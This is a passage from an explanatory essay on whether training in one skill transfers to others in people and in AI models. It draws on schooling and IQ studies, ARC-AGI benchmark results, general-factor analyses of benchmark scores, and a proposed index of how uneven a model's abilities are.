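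Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, quotes Sutskever's claim in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026). Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. One example is a word problem that Apple researchers gave to several models. In it, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, since the small kiwis still count. Irrelevant details like this made all the models substantially less accurate.

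Mitchell also warns against giving models tests designed for people, because the designers assumed that nobody taking them would have memorised much of the internet. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming questions published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The first student's contest score has the same problem.

However, Mitchell argues that training a model doesn't resemble human learning, because people explore the world, act on it and care about the results, while a model passively predicts text. If the two processes are that different, experiments on human practice are weak evidence about models, whatever their results.

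### Which stage of training resembles practice

The human experiments gave a limited amount of practice to people who already had many other skills. The English pupils had 30 hours of chess, and even Faloon's 230 hours came after two decades of learning other things. Pretraining, by contrast, creates nearly all of a model's abilities from text on almost every subject.

Training a pretrained model further on one subject, such as mathematics, is closer to what the human studies test, because it adds narrow practice to existing abilities. But researchers have already tested directly whether this training improves models' other skills, with mixed results, so experiments on pupils learning chess can't add much.

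Sutskever also doubted the comparison, telling Patel that pretraining has no human equivalent. When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, Sutskever replied that pretraining is meant to fill the role of both. But he said a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows far less, yet somehow understands what they do know more deeply.

Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors needed those abilities for millions of years. It is a weaker explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved to do them. Sutskever inferred that people must simply have a better way of learning. That doesn't quite follow, because evolution may have given people older abilities that programming uses, such as planning ahead or keeping track of objects.

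### What a year of school adds

Schooling may be a better comparison for pretraining than chess lessons are, because it lasts for years, covers many subjects and takes place while the mind is still developing. It also raises scores on intelligence tests. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. People who do well on these tests tend to stay in education longer, so the paper included only studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from this tendency.

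| What the studies compared | Gain per extra year, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of education | 1.2 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The average across all the studies was 3.4 points, or about 0.23 SD. One of the studies of legal changes examined Norway, which added two years of compulsory schooling at different times in different areas. Each extra year raised young men's scores, measured when they entered military service, by about 3.7 points.

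The cutoff studies use the fact that two children born a few weeks apart can differ by a year of school. Researchers estimate how much scores normally rise with age and subtract this from the difference in the children's scores. These studies found the largest gains, but they tested children aged about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood. The other two kinds of study found benefits in old age.

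A short experiment can reveal little about the effects of years of broad education. A school year contains roughly 1,000 hours of lessons. If those hours add 3.4 IQ points at a steady rate, 30 hours would add 0.1 points, or less than 0.01 SD, which is too small for any chess trial to detect. The chess and memory results are therefore evidence against large, quick benefits, but they don't show that long and varied training has no general effect.

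Researchers disagree about whether the extra IQ points from schooling reflect higher general ability or many separate skills that the tests happen to use. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) examined the scores of 1,091 Scots on ten tests taken at about 70. Most of them had also taken an intelligence test at 11. If schooling had worked by raising general ability, it should have raised each score in proportion to how strongly that test reflects general ability.

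A statistical model in which schooling affected particular skills fitted the results better. Education was directly linked to seven of the tests, most strongly to one that measures memory for stories. It had no reliable direct link to the three that involved holding a short sequence in mind, such as repeating digits backwards. Nobody had assigned these people to longer or shorter schooling, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

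In the cutoff studies, an extra year of school raised scores by 6.2 points on tests of material that schools teach, such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 points on other tests. Direct teaching therefore seems to explain only part of the benefit. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests why the other scores might rise. School mainly teaches specific knowledge, but it may also demand more memory and reasoning than the work a young person would otherwise do.

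The smallest estimate in the table, 1.2 points, may be too high. It uses early test scores to compare people of similar ability, but those scores contain errors. Suppose two children both score 110, one on a lucky day and the other on an unlucky one. The unlucky child is more able, and so more likely to go to university and to score well later, even if university adds nothing. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, 2024) corrected for such errors, and for a coarse adult test, in data on people born in Britain in 1970. This lowered the estimated benefit of higher education to 0.4 points a year. The correction doesn't apply to the studies of legal changes or cutoff dates.

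If pretraining is like school, we should expect models to gain broad competence, much of it made up of specific skills, and perhaps a modest general benefit. This is quite different from what we would expect from the chess trials. But schooling is a loose comparison too, because pupils don't learn by predicting trillions of words.

### How much experience a new skill takes

A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of 15. A model trained on 10 trillion words gets about 90,000 times as many. On this measure people learn far more efficiently, although the count leaves out everything the child sees and touches.

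This compares how much experience people and models need to learn everything they know, not how much they need to learn one new skill. The teenager who learns to drive in ten hours already has years of practice at seeing and moving. Sutskever remembers that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. For a model, the equivalent of those ten hours is the new experience it needs to learn a skill after training.

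ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the controls, rules and goal of short turn-based games without instructions. Its makers, ARC Prize, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out people who didn't complete the level, so it probably makes people look quicker than they were.

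The score depended heavily on how the model kept track of earlier moves. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for preserving its reasoning between moves, but at most 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it chose to keep. The games are also simpler than most real work because they have fixed rules and definite goals.

Two older tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, use still puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize lists these scores for 2026, in per cent:

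| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

The leading models have nearly solved all three tests. Progress on the games was especially fast. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% on them earlier in the year, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

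Success on the still puzzles did not guarantee success on the games. GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, did well on the puzzles but failed almost every game. GPT-6 was only slightly better than GPT-5.6 on the puzzles but far better on the games. OpenAI's system for preserving reasoning can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without it.

OpenAI may have trained GPT-6 on many similar games, in which case its success would be near transfer from practised games to new ones of the same kind. Even so, the best models now need less experience than a typical person to learn an unfamiliar game of this sort. Sutskever's 2025 claim is therefore too broad for the models of late 2026, though it may still hold for skills that are harder to define, such as judging what a client wants.

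### Why test scores rise together

Mitchell's claim that one skill predicts another in people goes back at least to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. To measure this, researchers calculate a weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this sum, the first principal component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. Psychologists call this sum the general factor, or *g*.

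The general factor is compatible with the training experiments, in which memory training didn't improve reasoning. People who score higher on memory tests also tend to score higher on reasoning tests, but that correlation compares different people, while training changes one person. Similarly, people with long arms tend to have long legs, but lengthening a person's arms wouldn't lengthen their legs.

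Psychologists disagree about what causes the correlation. Spearman proposed a kind of mental energy that all tasks draw on. Godfrey Thomson argued that each test samples many small processes, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. Others think that gains in one ability lead to gains in others during childhood. If so, some transfer occurs, but perhaps too slowly to detect in an experiment lasting a few weeks.

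Models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test for models) tend to do well on others too. Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models that have taken several, and a model gets a higher rating for doing well on harder benchmarks. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found that the typical rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

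This is compatible with Mitchell's view because benchmark scores are averages over many questions. A model that outscores other models in both mathematics and law may still be misled by an irrelevant detail in a word problem, such as five kiwis being small. When we compare models, then, skill in one subject predicts skill in another, even if a model's success on one question is a poor guide to its success on a similar one.

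Estimates of how much variation a single factor explains in models range widely:

- About half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.
- 75%, across 156 models and ten benchmarks, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).
- 90%, across 19 models and five benchmarks, in Krakauer's analysis.

These figures are hard to compare with one another or with the human range, partly because the share depends on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate equally at *r*, then:

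share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With *r* at 0.5, the first component explains 60% of the variation in 5 tests but only about 51% in 40.

Krakauer also reports that the share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, and suggests that models were becoming more specialised. But the later group contained only four models and four tests. With so few, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance even if the scores were unrelated, so the fall is very weak evidence of specialisation. Krakauer acknowledges that the group is too small for a statistical conclusion.

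### Correlation without transfer

Models' scores could rise together even if training on one subject never helped with another. Suppose a developer releases four models, one a year. Each year it adds more mathematics text to the training data, which improves only mathematics, and more legal text, which improves only law. If the models score 40, 55, 70 and 85 in mathematics and 30, 45, 60 and 75 in law, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly without any transfer between the subjects.

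Krakauer and Epoch AI both warn that comparing old models with new ones inflates correlations in this way. Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text, so a subject well covered in one model's training data is probably well covered in that of others.

Size also matters, because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed model scores from a public leaderboard. In a standard analysis, there was one dominant factor, which seemed to reflect mainly model size. It disappeared when Kearns accounted for size separately. Size can raise every score even if learning one subject doesn't improve performance in another, because a larger model may have room to learn more about each.

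Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all.

The second-largest component in Epoch AI's analysis is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it do well at tasks such as operating a computer and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic's concentration on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component was only borderline significant, and it describes models from 2025 and earlier.

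In a contingent world, models would be weak outside their training, which is the conclusion of the argument from human practice. Developers could keep adding tasks to the training data, but each improvement would need its own data and computing power instead of resulting from progress on other tasks.

### The jaggedness index

Even a perfect correlation between subjects doesn't mean a model is equally good at all of them. Every model in a series could be far above people in mathematics and below them in visual reasoning, with both scores rising together. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose an index for this unevenness within a single model, using two Gemini models as examples.

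They first convert each of a model's scores into human standard deviations:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The index is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values across all the tasks, so it is 0 if the model's lead or deficit relative to people is the same on every task. Limiting *z* to a range, such as −3 to 3, keeps one extreme result from dominating the index.

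The example uses two tests. One is the 2025 AIME, a competition of 15 mathematics problems, on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The other is ARC-AGI-1, with a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the AIME, so its *z* is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. The full results were:

| Model | AIME score | *z* | ARC-AGI-1 score | *z* | Index |
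|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the *z* values. For Gemini 3 Pro, that is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91. The newer model is less jagged by this measure because it improved more in visual reasoning, where it had been weaker.

A model that gets everything right on these two tests still has an index of 0.47 rather than 0, because full marks give a *z* of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. This unevenness reflects the human scores and the maximum mark on each test, since a perfect model has no weakness on either.

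The choice of tasks can matter more than the difference between the models. If we add a third task on which Gemini 3 Pro is three standard deviations below people, as it might be for transcribing music, its index rises from 0.91 to 2.19, well above the older model's score on the original two tasks. Morris and colleagues present those two tasks only as an illustration, and suggest using a list of perhaps ten to twenty abilities. But many lists would be reasonable, and each would give a different result.

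The index also depends on the comparison group. People who take the AIME are unusually good at mathematics. If average adults would solve a mean of 0.5 problems, with a standard deviation of 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's *z* would be 12.7. If its ARC-AGI-1 result stayed the same, its index would be 6.86 without a limit, 2.01 with a limit of 3, and 1.66 with a limit of 2.3, a value Morris and colleagues also mention. A limit can also hide unevenness completely. With a limit of 3, a model that was 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 12 above on another would have an index of 0.

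We would also expect a person's index to be above 0. If people's scores on two tests followed a normal distribution and correlated at 0.5, the gap between a person's two *z* values would average about 0.8, and the index would average 0.4. About 7% of people would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, but fewer than 1 in 300 would be as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. By this rough measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile would be very unusual for a person and Gemini 3 Pro's only somewhat unusual.

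A falling index is not evidence of transfer, though, since Google could have trained Gemini 3 Pro directly on visual puzzles. Transfer could even raise the index, if training on mathematics improved a model's visual reasoning a little and its mathematics a lot.
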